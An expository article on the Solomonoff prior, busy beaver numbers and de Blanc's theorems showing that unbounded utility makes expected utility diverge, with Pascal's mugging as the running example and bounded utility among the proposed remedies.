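# Alternatives to the Solomonoff prior that give very large outcomes less weight

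## The Solomonoff prior and very large numbers

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence arrives. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates observations, and gives it a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program. Simple hypotheses therefore start out more probable than complicated ones, in line with Occam's razor, and every hypothesis that a computer can run starts with a probability above zero. Theorists regard the prior as an ideal standard for prediction that no real computer can meet exactly.

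Using the same probabilities to make decisions causes a problem. The length of a program measures how hard a hypothesis is to state, which has little to do with how much is at stake if it is true. A few dozen bits are enough to describe a number of lives too large for anyone to write out in digits. Someone who multiplies probability by value can therefore find that a far-fetched story about enormous stakes outweighs every ordinary consideration. One response is to cap the value that any outcome can have. Another is to replace the prior with one that gives very large outcomes less weight. The drawback of replacing the Solomonoff prior is that the generous weights that cause this problem also make it a strong predictor.

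### Programs and their lengths

A universal machine U is a computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. A program for U is a finite string of bits. Some programs halt, meaning they print an output and stop. Others run forever, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will halt. A program that takes inputs computes a total function if it halts on every input, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program does this.

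Program lengths can be turned into probabilities only if the programs are self-delimiting, which means that each program marks where it ends and none is the beginning of another. If 10 and 101 were both programs, a machine that had read 10 would have no rule for whether to stop. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one self-delimiting code, which starts with a 1 for each binary digit of the text's length, followed by a 0, the length and then the text. A text of 1,000 bits needs ten ones, a zero and the ten binary digits of 1,000, so it grows to 1,021 bits.

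Suppose we choose the program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. The probability of getting a particular program p of length |p| bits is 2^(−|p|). No program is a prefix of another, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most one (Kraft's inequality).

The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x:

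K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a million ones has a small K because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million. For a whole number n, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives the bound K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n, plus a constant. This is roughly the number of bits needed to write n in binary and mark where it ends. Numbers with a pattern can have a much smaller K.

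### The prior over numbers and over sequences

The probability that a coin-tossed program halts with the number x as its output is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all programs p that output x.

This is the Solomonoff prior over single numbers. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum. Leonid Levin proved that m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor (Andreev, 2017, *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*), so the longer programs for x increase the sum by at most a constant factor.

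Observations usually arrive one after another, and for sequences the prior needs a slightly different machine, one that prints bits in order, never erases any and may go on forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the prior as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over programs p whose output begins with x.

Only programs just long enough to produce x count toward M(x), and their extensions add nothing. So M(x) is the probability that a random program's output starts with x. Suppose a 20-bit program prints zeros forever. It adds 2^(−20), about one in a million, to the probability of a run of zeros of any length. A fair coin would give a run of 1,000 zeros a probability of 2^(−1000). After x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

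Both m and M are semimeasures, meaning that their probabilities may sum to less than one. The missing probability belongs to programs that never halt, in the case of m, or that print x and then nothing more, in the case of M.

A second way of writing M is closer to ordinary Bayesian practice. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is a weighted average of the predictions of all hypotheses h, including those that assign probabilities themselves:

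M(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x), with w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

Here h(x) is the probability of x if h is true, and w(h) is the prior weight of h.

### Dominance and full support

Writers call a prior "universal" in two senses, and a prior can be universal in one of them without the other. In the strong sense it has dominance: P dominates Q if some constant c > 0 makes P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every x. In the weak sense it has full support, which means that it gives positive probability to every total computable function. (A sequence of bits is such a function, from positions to bits.)

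The Solomonoff prior has both properties. Dominance follows from the weighted average, since dropping every term except the one for h leaves M(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), where the constant c is the weight of h.

A prior can give every positive whole number some probability and still not dominate another prior. Let P(n) = 1/(n(n+1)), which is positive for every n from 1 upwards and sums to one. Let Q put all its probability on powers of two, with Q(2^k) = 2^(−k−1). At the number 2^k, Q is more than 2^(k−1) times as large as P. This ratio grows without limit as k rises, so P does not dominate Q, whereas the prior m dominates both.

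### What a low prior weight costs

Suppose the truth is a hypothesis h that fixes every bit of the sequence, and a predictor always guesses the bit that its prior makes more likely. Whenever the guess is wrong, the true bit had a conditional probability of at most one half, so the probability that the prior gives to the true sequence at least halves. That probability can never fall below w, the weight of h, because h alone contributes w to it. After e errors, then, w ≤ 2^(−e), and so

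number of errors ≤ log₂(1/w).

For the Solomonoff prior, with w = 2^(−K(h)), the limit on errors is K(h). If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most about 1,000 errors over an infinite sequence. A prior that gives this hypothesis a millionth of that weight raises the limit by about 20 errors. The predictor may do much better than the limit, but the limit can be used to compare all priors on the same scale.

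Hutter proves a smoother version, in which the probabilities given to wrong bits along the true sequence add up to at most ln(1/w). When h is probabilistic, ln(1/w) also bounds the expected sum of the squared differences between the prior's predictions and the true probabilities. He also shows that the Solomonoff weights are close to the best available. If a simple program can compute another set of weights, or approximate it from below, those weights improve the bound for any hypothesis by at most a constant. A counting argument shows that, for most hypotheses, a number of errors proportional to K(h) is unavoidable.

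If P dominates Q with constant c, then replacing Q with P adds at most log₂(1/c) to the limit for every hypothesis. Full support guarantees only that the limit for each total function is finite, so it may exceed the limit under another prior by ten for one hypothesis and by a billion for another.

### Three grades of computability

A prior is computable if an algorithm can calculate its probabilities to any stated accuracy. For example, the prior 1/(n(n+1)) can be calculated by long division.

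The prior m is lower semicomputable, so an algorithm can approximate it from below, but the algorithm gives no bound on the error. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to its estimate of m(x) whenever a program p outputs x. After a year the estimate might be 0.031. If a three-bit program is still running, it may halt the next day with output x and add 0.125, or it may run forever.

A quantity is limit-computable if an algorithm's guesses eventually settle on it, even if they move up and down on the way. Estimates of the prediction M(x1)/M(x) can move both ways because the estimates of its numerator and denominator both keep rising. They might begin at 0.1 and 0.2, for a ratio of 0.5. A program that prints x0 then raises the denominator to 0.4, and the ratio drops to 0.25. Another that prints x1 raises the two estimates to 0.3 and 0.6, which returns the ratio to 0.5. Leike and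 Hutter prove that these conditional probabilities are limit-computable but that no algorithm can approximate them purely from below or purely from above.

They also give a short proof that M is not computable. Suppose an algorithm could calculate M's predictions. Then another algorithm could generate a sequence by always printing the bit that M makes less likely. That sequence is computable, so it has some positive weight w, and a predictor using M makes at most log₂(1/w) errors on it. But the predictor is wrong at every step, which contradicts this bound. With small adjustments for rounding, the same argument shows that any prior whose predictions an algorithm can calculate must give zero probability to some computable sequence.

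### What the choice of machine changes

Everything so far depends on the machine U, and the theory doesn't identify one machine as correct. This dependence is limited because any universal machine can run a translator for any other. If the translator is c bits long, K(x) rises by at most c for every x, so probabilities change by a factor of at most 2^c and error limits by at most c. Dominance and full support still hold. Hutter considers a constant of 100 bits reasonable and one of 2^500 bits clearly unreasonable.

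Individual probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine. A 100-bit translator between machines can change the weight of a given hypothesis by a factor of about 10^30, and an adversary can choose a machine that needs a much longer translator. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a machine might have no program of L bits or fewer, in which case a predictor using its prior is not guaranteed to make fewer than L errors on even the simplest sequence. The consequences are worse for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions with a Solomonoff-type prior. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that assigns high probability to zero reward forever after any departure from some chosen policy. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected rewards do not get too close to zero, and so never learns that the prediction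 is false.

### Large numbers with short programs

Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation expresses numbers that are too large to write practically with ordinary exponents. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27. Two arrows make a tower of exponents, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol.

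Comparing program lengths requires a fixed programming language. *The largest number representable in 64 bits* (2026) uses binary lambda calculus, which encodes Alonzo Church's notation for functions in bits and has no built-in arithmetic. The number n is written as the instruction "apply a function n times", which takes 5n + 6 bits. Applying the number a to the number b gives b^a, so "2 10" means 100, "2 10 10" means 10^100, and "2 10 10 10" means a googolplex. The following lengths are counted in this code and are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

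| Number | Decimal digits | Program | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^100 | 101 | (λx. 2 x x) 10 | 84 bits |
| Googolplex | 10^100 + 1 | (λx. 2 x x x) 10 | 88 bits |
| 3↑↑↑3 | more than a googolplex | (λt. t t t (λx. x t) (λy. y)) 3 | 52 bits |

Describing a googolplex takes four more bits than describing a googol, which lowers the guaranteed weight by a factor of 16. Describing 3↑↑↑3 takes fewer bits than describing a googolplex, because writing 3 takes fewer bits than writing 10. *The largest number representable in 64 bits* gives a 49-bit program whose output exceeds Graham's number, which is built by letting the number of arrows grow through 64 rounds. The output of a 61-bit program is far larger still.

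Most numbers of this size have no short program, because fewer than 2^100 programs are under 100 bits long and there are far more numbers than that below a googolplex. The prior therefore gives nearly all of them a minute weight, but the few with a simple pattern keep a substantial one. The prior also does not account for how long a program takes to run, whereas the speed prior gives less weight to slower programs.

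### The busy beaver function

How large can a number get for a given length? The busy beaver function BB(n) is the largest number that any halting program of at most n bits outputs. In terms of complexity, it is the largest N with K(N) ≤ n. (Andreev writes it BP(n), to separate it from versions based on other kinds of program.)

BB eventually exceeds every computable function. If a program of c bits computes a function f, then another program can combine that code with a self-delimiting code for the number n and output f(n) + 1. This second program is about c + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n bits long. For large n, that is less than n, so BB(n) is at least f(n) + 1. For example, if the program for f is 500 bits long, encoding n = 1,000 adds about 20 bits. The total is well under 1,000 bits, so BB(1000) is larger than f(1000).

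Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* gives a related argument for a version that counts running time instead of output. If there were a computable upper limit on the running times of halting programs, an algorithm could decide whether a program halts by running it up to that limit. A program still running then would never halt. Since no algorithm can decide halting, no such computable limit exists.

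Tibor Radó's 1962 version also counts running time. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n internal states can take before halting when started on a blank tape. The table also gives the length of such a machine in a simple binary code, to show how S(n) grows with length in bits.

| States | Length in bits | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |
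| 4 | 40 | 107 |
| 5 | 50 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 60 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 |
| 7 | 70 | more than 2↑¹¹2↑¹¹3 (eleven arrows each time) |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof of the fifth value, the first new one in over 40 years. The proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, settles the behaviour of 181,385,789 machines. For six states there is only a lower bound. A contributor who goes by mxdys raised it in June 2025 and, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, raised it again nine days later. The current bound is a tower of tens whose height is the value of a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is the value of a tower of about eight tens. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page of the online collaboration behind the five-state proof, still lists this as the record and counts 608 machines undecided on 30 October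 2026.

Eventually, the exact values can no longer be proved. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, the value of S(748) cannot be proved from them.

### The running case

In expected utility theory, a decision-maker evaluates each action by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the value of the outcome it predicts and adding up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. Hutter (2003) defines his ideal agent by this rule in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The utility function measures the value of each outcome, and it is unbounded if it has no upper limit, as when it counts happy lives.

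Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about maximizing expected value. A stranger asks a passer-by for a small sum and promises an immense benefit in return, by means nobody can check. The passer-by thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But the stranger can name any number, and if the number is large enough, the probability times the benefit exceeds the value of the money.

In the version that serves as the running case, a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives in exchange for five dollars, and the shortest program for the hypothesis that the stranger is telling the truth is 1,000 bits long. Those bits have to cover the relevant physics, the stranger's powers and the stranger's honesty; the number itself needs fewer than 90. The Solomonoff weight is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). The expected number of lives saved by paying is

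10^(10^100) × 10^(−301) = 10^(10^100 − 301).

Multiplying by the story's probability reduces the exponent from 10^100 to 10^100 − 301. On the same scale, saving everyone now alive for certain would be worth about 10^10 lives.

Small corrections make no difference. A different universal machine might make the hypothesis 900 or 1,100 bits long, which would change its weight to about 10^(−271) or 10^(−331). Trillion-to-one evidence against the stranger lowers the exponent by another 12. The opposite hypothesis, that paying the stranger causes a googolplex deaths, may have a similar length, but the two cancel only if their weights are exactly equal. If one program is a single bit longer than the other, half of the shorter one's product remains, with the same sign. The passer-by also has more than one such hypothesis to consider. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009)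 shows that with an unbounded computable utility function and a prior of this kind, expected utility gives no way to choose between policies.

The expected benefit would fall to a single life only if the stranger's story had a weight of one in a googolplex, the weight of a hypothesis about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long. A prior can assign the story that weight directly. But the limit on errors then rises from 1,000 to 3.3 × 10^100, and if the story is true, the passer-by is not guaranteed to believe it before making that many errors.

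## Why expected values diverge under a universal prior

The stranger's story about a googolplex lives is one hypothesis among infinitely many. In others, the five dollars would save 3↑↑↑3 lives, or Graham's number of lives. Expected utility exists only if the sum of probability times utility over all the hypotheses converges. Under the Solomonoff prior, it fails to converge for every computable utility function that has no upper limit. Peter de Blanc proved that it also fails to converge under much steeper penalties on complexity, as long as an algorithm can calculate a lower limit on each program's weight.

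### The tail of the prior

The tail of a distribution at N is the total probability of all numbers above N. Under the prior 1/(n(n+1)), the tail at N is 1/(N+1), so it falls below one in a million when N reaches a million. The tail of the universal prior m, which Andreev studies, stays above 2^(−k) until N is roughly the busy beaver number BB(k).

The tail at BB(k) is easy to bound from below. Some program of at most k bits outputs BB(k), and adding one to its output takes a fixed number b of extra bits. So BB(k) + 1 has a weight of at least 2^(−k−b), and the tail at BB(k) is at least that large.

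The other direction limits how much larger the tail can be. Andreev describes an algorithm that takes a number n and approximates m from below. Whenever the estimated probability beyond the last number on its list exceeds 2^(−n), the algorithm adds a new number, larger than every number with a positive estimate so far. Each addition leaves at least 2^(−n) of probability behind, so the list has at most 2^n entries, and the tail beyond the last entry is at most 2^(−n). The position of that entry in the list fits into n bits. A self-delimiting program for it must also state n, which takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n more bits. Together the two directions give, for some constant C,

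2^(−k−b) ≤ tail of m at BB(k) ≤ C · k (log₂ k)² · 2^(−k).

At k = 1,000 the factor k (log₂ k)² is about 100,000, equivalent to 17 bits of program length. Some factor of this kind is unavoidable. Andreev's results imply that for infinitely many k the tail at BB(k) is at least k · 2^(−k), even though the shortest program for any single number above BB(k) is longer than k bits. The tail can be this large because it sums the small weights of many numbers.

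Because BB outgrows every computable function, the tail of m falls to zero more slowly than any computable function. Let r(N) be a computable function that falls to zero, and let f(k) be the first N at which r is below 2^(−k). Since f is computable, BB(k − b) exceeds f(k) once k is large enough. The tail of m at f(k) is then at least 2^(−k), which is greater than r(f(k)). This holds even if r is 1/log* N, where log* N is the number of times you take the base-2 logarithm of N to get down to 1. At N = 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits, 1/log* N is still 1/5.

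A tail this heavy makes the mean infinite. The mean of a random whole number is the sum of its tails at N = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the tail of m is eventually larger than 1/N, whose sum is infinite. The contributions of individual numbers to the mean also have no upper limit, because BB(k) + 1 contributes more than BB(k) · 2^(−k−b), which grows without limit as k increases.

### A proof from dominance

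The mean is infinite for a more basic reason, which applies to any prior P that dominates every computable distribution. Consider the distribution

Q(n) = c/n², with c = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The mean of Q(n) = c/n² is the sum of n · c/n² = c/n over all n, which is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite limit. Since P dominates Q, there is a constant a > 0 with P(n) ≥ a · Q(n) for every n. The mean of P is therefore at least a times the mean of Q, so it is also infinite.

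For the prior m, this follows from a standard result, which *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (Teixeira, Matos and colleagues, 2009) states in general form: m dominates every semimeasure that an algorithm can approximate from below, meaning that m is at least a positive constant times that semimeasure. For Q, the constant is about 2^(−K(Q)) (the paper's printed version omits the minus sign). If the program for Q takes 100 bits, the numbers up to N contribute at least 2^(−100) · 0.61 · ln N to the mean. This lower bound reaches 1 when N has about 9 × 10^29 digits and exceeds 10^70 when N is a googolplex.

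Without dominance the mean can be finite. The distribution 2^(−n) gives every positive whole number some probability, and its mean is 2.

The same argument works for any computable utility function without an upper limit. For each positive integer j, an algorithm can search through the possible outcomes until it finds one with utility at least 2^j. Let Q give that outcome probability 2^(−j). Q is computable, and its expected utility is infinite because each j adds at least 2^(−j) · 2^j = 1. Expected utility therefore also diverges under any prior that dominates Q. For large j, the Solomonoff prior gives these outcomes far more probability than 2^(−j), because the program "find the first outcome with utility at least 2^j" only needs to contain j. For j = 1,000, that takes about 17 bits on top of the fixed part of the program.

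Diminishing returns don't prevent this divergence. Someone who values N lives at log₂ log₂ N would value a googolplex lives at only about 334, but this utility function is computable and unbounded, so its expectation is still infinite. If utility has no lower limit either, the negative terms add up to negative infinity, and expected utility is undefined.

Evidence doesn't remove the problem, because a program can contain all the evidence so far as a list. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, describes a family of programs that store every observation up to now and then simulate m↑↑↑m long, happy lives. Each program is C + log₂ m bits long, where C covers everything except the number m. Its weight is about 2^(−C)/m, and the sum of (m↑↑↑m)/m over all m diverges. A self-delimiting code for m needs slightly more bits, but the sum still diverges. Storing a lifetime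 of observations makes C enormous, but C is the same for every m, so it doesn't affect the divergence.

### A St Petersburg gamble held as a hypothesis

A single hypothesis can make expected utility infinite. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n units of value if the first heads comes on toss n. The probability of this is 2^(−n), so each n contributes 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite even though every possible payout is finite.

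A short program can calculate these probabilities, so the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to the hypothesis that a lottery somewhere in the world pays out in this way. If the hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, its contribution to expected utility is 2^(−1000) × (1 + 1 + 1 + …), which is infinite, although it takes 2^1000 terms to reach 1. The same problem arises for any prior that gives positive weight to one such hypothesis, even if the prior lacks dominance.

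The infinite value also doesn't give the passer-by a reason to pay. If he keeps his five dollars, he still has some chance of playing the gamble, so keeping the money has infinite expected value too. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that standard theory gives the same value, +∞, to a St Petersburg gamble, a one-half chance of playing it, and a version with every payout doubled.

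Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that preferences of this kind have a defect with practical consequences. In their example, Lin values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite number of dollars, because a version that stops after n tosses is already worth n dollars. Someone in another town offers her $100 plus a ticket to a second, independent St Petersburg gamble in exchange for hers. The ride costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second ticket has paid $16. The swap would now give her $116, but her own ticket is worth more than that to her, so she keeps it and goes home, having lost the $50 she spent on the ride.

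She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had paid, since every payout is finite. Lin therefore violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, and B is at least as good as A given each one. The principle then requires B to be at least as good as A before the answer is known. One reply is that a person's choices at different times don't have to be consistent. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would equally undermine the finite version of the principle, which is part of orthodox decision theory. The principle restricts preferences between gambles and is compatible with infinitely valuable outcomes, so their argument is not one for bounded utility.

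Ord proposes to keep unbounded utilities and make the infinite totals more precise. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … then equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, so doubling the gamble's payouts doubles its value. However, Russell and Isaacs argue against giving the gamble any value, hyperreal or otherwise. If an outcome were worth exactly ω, Lin would rather keep it than exchange it for a gamble that is certain to pay a finite amount, so the gamble can't be worth ω to her. Under the Solomonoff prior, a hyperreal sum could also change with the order in which the programs are listed, and there is no evident reason to prefer one order.

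### De Blanc's theorem

The proofs so far use either dominance or a probabilistic hypothesis. A prior could have neither if it allowed only deterministic hypotheses and gave an L-bit program a weight of 2^(−2^L) instead of 2^(−L). A 10-bit program would then have a weight of 2^(−1024). *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that expected utility diverges even under such a prior.

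In de Blanc's setting, an agent submits whole numbers to an unknown function h and receives whole numbers back. The agent has tested finitely many inputs and needs to know the expected utility of submitting another number, k. Its hypotheses include every total computable function that agrees with the results so far. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … be a list of all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. If φₙ is one of the hypotheses, its weight is at least ρ(n), where ρ is a computable function and ρ(n) is positive. The weights themselves don't have to be computable. De Blanc allows utility functions that are negative or uncomputable, provided that their absolute value stays above some computable function that has no upper limit. The steps are easier to follow if the utility function U is computable, non-negative and unbounded.

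The proof begins with a function similar to the busy beaver function, BB. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the programs φ₀ to φₓ gives on input k, ignoring those that never halt. Unlike BB, which limits programs by length, B limits them by their position in the list.

De Blanc's lemma is that for every total computable function f, B(x) exceeds f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose B(x) exceeded f(x) for only finitely many x. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own place in the list, so some program, at place e, outputs F(e) on every input. B(e) is at least F(e), because e is among the places that B(e) covers. But F is larger than B everywhere, which is a contradiction.

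The next step converts programs with large outputs into hypotheses with large utilities. De Blanc defines a computable map G that takes a place n in the list and returns the place of a new program. On inputs that the agent has already tested, the new program prints the known results. On any other input, it runs φₙ on k and prints the first number whose utility is at least φₙ(k). If φₙ halts on k, the new program halts on every input and agrees with all the evidence, so it is one of the hypotheses. It predicts that submitting k yields a utility of at least φₙ(k).

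Finally, the proof compares utilities with weights. Let q(x) be the largest of the values 1/ρ(G(0)), …, 1/ρ(G(x)), rounded up to a whole number. (If ρ is zero or negative at some place, the program there isn't a hypothesis, so q can skip it.) The function q is computable because ρ and G are. By the lemma, B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, one of the programs φᵢ with i ≤ j outputs B(j), and the hypothesis that G builds from it satisfies

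utility at k ≥ B(j) > q(j) ≥ 1/ρ(G(i)) ≥ 1/weight.

Its weight times its utility is therefore greater than 1. B grows without limit, so infinitely many hypotheses satisfy this inequality. The terms of a convergent series must shrink towards zero, so the expected utility of submitting k doesn't converge. Expected utility always converges when utility is bounded, and de Blanc concludes that for a computable utility function the expectation converges if and only if the function is bounded.

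The steep prior, which gives an L-bit program weight 2^(−2^L), fails for the same reason. This weight is computable from L, and for large L the largest output of an L-bit program is far greater than 2^(2^L). Any other computable penalty on length also fails.

### Agents that act over time

In the 2007 setting, the agent evaluates one input to a fixed function. In his 2009 paper, de Blanc considers an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives a perception, which may depend on all its actions so far. A hypothesis is now an environment, meaning a function from sequences of actions to perceptions. The agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing the next action from the history. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

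An infinite sequence never arrives in full, so de Blanc needs a version of "unbounded" that works with finite beginnings. He calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if, for any level of utility, an algorithm can recognise beginnings that guarantee at least that level. The algorithm may run forever on other beginnings. A count of happy lives that never goes down has this property, because once a billion lives have appeared in the record, the total can never fall below a billion.

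The proof follows the earlier one, with two changes. Since the recognising algorithm may not halt, the search for a beginning with utility above m runs it on all beginnings in parallel, for more and more steps, until it accepts one. The map G then produces an environment that replays the history so far, continues with the perceptions that the search found, and repeats a single arbitrary perception forever after. Such an environment predicts the history with certainty, so by Bayes' rule it has at least as much weight after the history as before. The expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined, and it is undefined if utility is computably unbounded in both directions.

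The environments in this proof ignore what the agent does, so they add the same terms to the expected utility of every policy. Cancelling these terms still doesn't let us compare policies by what is left. A small change to G gives environments that produce the high-utility perceptions only if the agent's next action is to pay the stranger, and another gives environments that produce them only if the agent refuses. Both families meet the same lower limits on weight, so the series of differences between the two policies has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1.

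De Blanc says the assumption that utility depends on perceptions is perhaps the most philosophically questionable one. He compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. The theorem doesn't cover utility functions that depend on something other than perceptions, and he leaves open whether the argument extends to them.

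### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that every total computable hypothesis that fits the evidence has positive weight, that a single total computable function ρ bounds these weights from below using only a program's position in the list, and that utility is unbounded in a way an algorithm can exploit.

An attempted counterexample that appeared online in 2011 shows how much the first of these matters. The writer, who accepted the other premises, chose a list of hypotheses f₁, f₂, f₃, … with

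fᵢ(k) = (2(1 − 1/2^k))^i

and gave fᵢ a weight of 3/4^i. These weights sum to one. The utility of an output was the output itself, which is unbounded. But fᵢ(k) is always below 2^i, so the expected utility of any input is at most the sum of 3 · 2^i/4^i, which is 3. The theorem appeared to be false.

The choice of list was a mistake because de Blanc's theorem applies only if the hypotheses include every total computable function that fits the evidence, and the list always leaves some out. For example, if f₄ fits the evidence, so does a function that agrees with f₄ on every input tested so far but behaves completely differently on the rest, and the list omits that function. The writer accepted this objection. The example does show that a smaller class of hypotheses can combine unbounded utility with a finite expectation.

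Nobody can repair the example by making a complete list and assigning the weights with equal care, because no algorithm can list exactly the total computable functions that fit the evidence. If one could, it could be used to compute a function that fits the evidence but differs from the nth function on the list at the nth untested input. This function would be total and computable but missing from the list.

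This is why de Blanc's theorems use a list of all programs, and it makes the premise about ρ stronger than it looks. For this reason, a commenter in the same discussion thought that people oversell the 2007 theorem. The function ρ must return a number for every program, even one that never halts and so isn't a hypothesis. For example, a program might run a long computation and then search for an outcome with a utility greater than the result. Nobody may know whether the computation ever finishes. If it does, the program is a hypothesis with a possibly gigantic utility, and ρ must give a positive lower limit on its weight that can be computed without first determining that utility.

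The commenter is right about what the proof needs, but that premise is easy to satisfy. The Solomonoff prior satisfies it because 2^(−L) can be computed from a program's length, L, without running the program. So does every prior that calculates a positive weight from a program's text alone. A prior that keeps every hypothesis can avoid the theorem only if its weights depend on what the programs do when they run or shrink faster than any computable function. Dividing each weight by the utility that the hypothesis predicts is an example of the first approach.

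### Utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity

The remaining premise is that an algorithm can exploit the absence of a limit on utility. De Blanc suggests an uncomputable utility function as one way to avoid divergence. For example, he writes in 2009 that if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but the expected utility of any policy is finite.

Whether this is true depends on the prior. The 2009 paper illustrates its premises with a prior that gives the i-th program in the list a weight proportional to 2^(−i). Writing i takes about log₂ i bits, so under a fixed computable policy the complexity of the resulting sequence is at most about log₂ i + 2 log₂ log i, plus a constant. The sum of 2^(−i) · log₂ i converges quickly, so de Blanc's remark holds for this prior. But these weights fall much faster than Solomonoff's. There are about 2^L programs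 of L bits, so a typical L-bit program is near position 2^L and has a weight of about 2^(−2^L).

For weights of 2^(−K(x)) the remark is false. The expected complexity is then the sum of K(x) · 2^(−K(x)) over all x, and Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that this sum diverges. The proof again uses dominance. Suppose the sum were some finite number d. Dividing each term by d would give a semimeasure,

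r(x) = K(x) · 2^(−K(x)) / d.

An algorithm can approximate r from below, except at finitely many x, which don't affect the argument. As it finds shorter programs for x, its estimate t of K(x) falls, and t · 2^(−t) rises as long as t is at least 2. The Solomonoff prior therefore dominates r, meaning that for some constant C, r(x) ≤ C · 2^(−K(x)) for all x. Cancelling 2^(−K(x)) gives K(x) ≤ C · d for every x. But there are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so K(x) has no upper limit, which is a contradiction.

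The result also holds for infinite sequences of perceptions. A run of n ones followed by zeros forever has the same complexity as the number n, up to a constant, so these sequences alone make the expectation infinite. Tadaki's theorem also covers slower-growing functions of K, including its logarithm rounded down to a whole number. Teixeira and colleagues prove a similar result with K(x) replaced by the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a set number of steps. This makes both the prior and the utility computable, but the sum still diverges.

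De Blanc's broader point still holds, because other uncomputable utility functions do have a finite expectation under the Solomonoff prior. Let the utility of N lives be the smallest k for which BB(k) is at least N. This utility has no upper limit, and its expected value is the sum over k of the tail of m at BB(k). By Andreev's bound, each term is at most about k (log₂ k)² · 2^(−k), so the sum is finite. If BB is defined using binary lambda calculus, where 49 bits are enough to exceed Graham's number, a googolplex lives would have a utility of at most 49. The passer-by would then keep his five dollars, but he would have no algorithm for computing the utility of an arbitrary number of lives.

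### Bounded utility

The main alternative to changing the prior is to give the utility function an upper and a lower limit. If utility always lies between −A and A, so does expected utility under any prior, and the Solomonoff prior keeps all its limits on prediction errors. In the running case, suppose no outcome can be worth more than 10^20 ordinary lives. The stranger's story, with a weight of about 10^(−301), then adds at most 10^(−281) lives to the value of paying. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with first seeing the need for a limit, in 1934, and Kenneth Arrow with a 1970 theorem that derives one from the conditions of expected utility theory. A common objection is that there seems to be no point at which another dollar, or another life saved, is worth nothing. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,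 replies that every addition can be worth something while the total stays finite, as with 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. Ord's objection, that a limit changes how people should rank options even when nothing infinite is involved, is harder to answer. Near the limit, saving another billion lives for certain may count for less than a slight improvement in the odds of something ordinary. It is also unclear where to set the limit, because a high one leaves people open to some versions of the mugging and a low one makes them indifferent to real differences in scale.

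In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous, non-negative utility function over histories. Continuity means that as a history gets longer, the utilities of all its possible continuations close in on a single value. They also assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Together, these assumptions imply that utility is bounded. Under these conditions, they prove that an optimal policy exists, using the Solomonoff-type weights 2^(−K).

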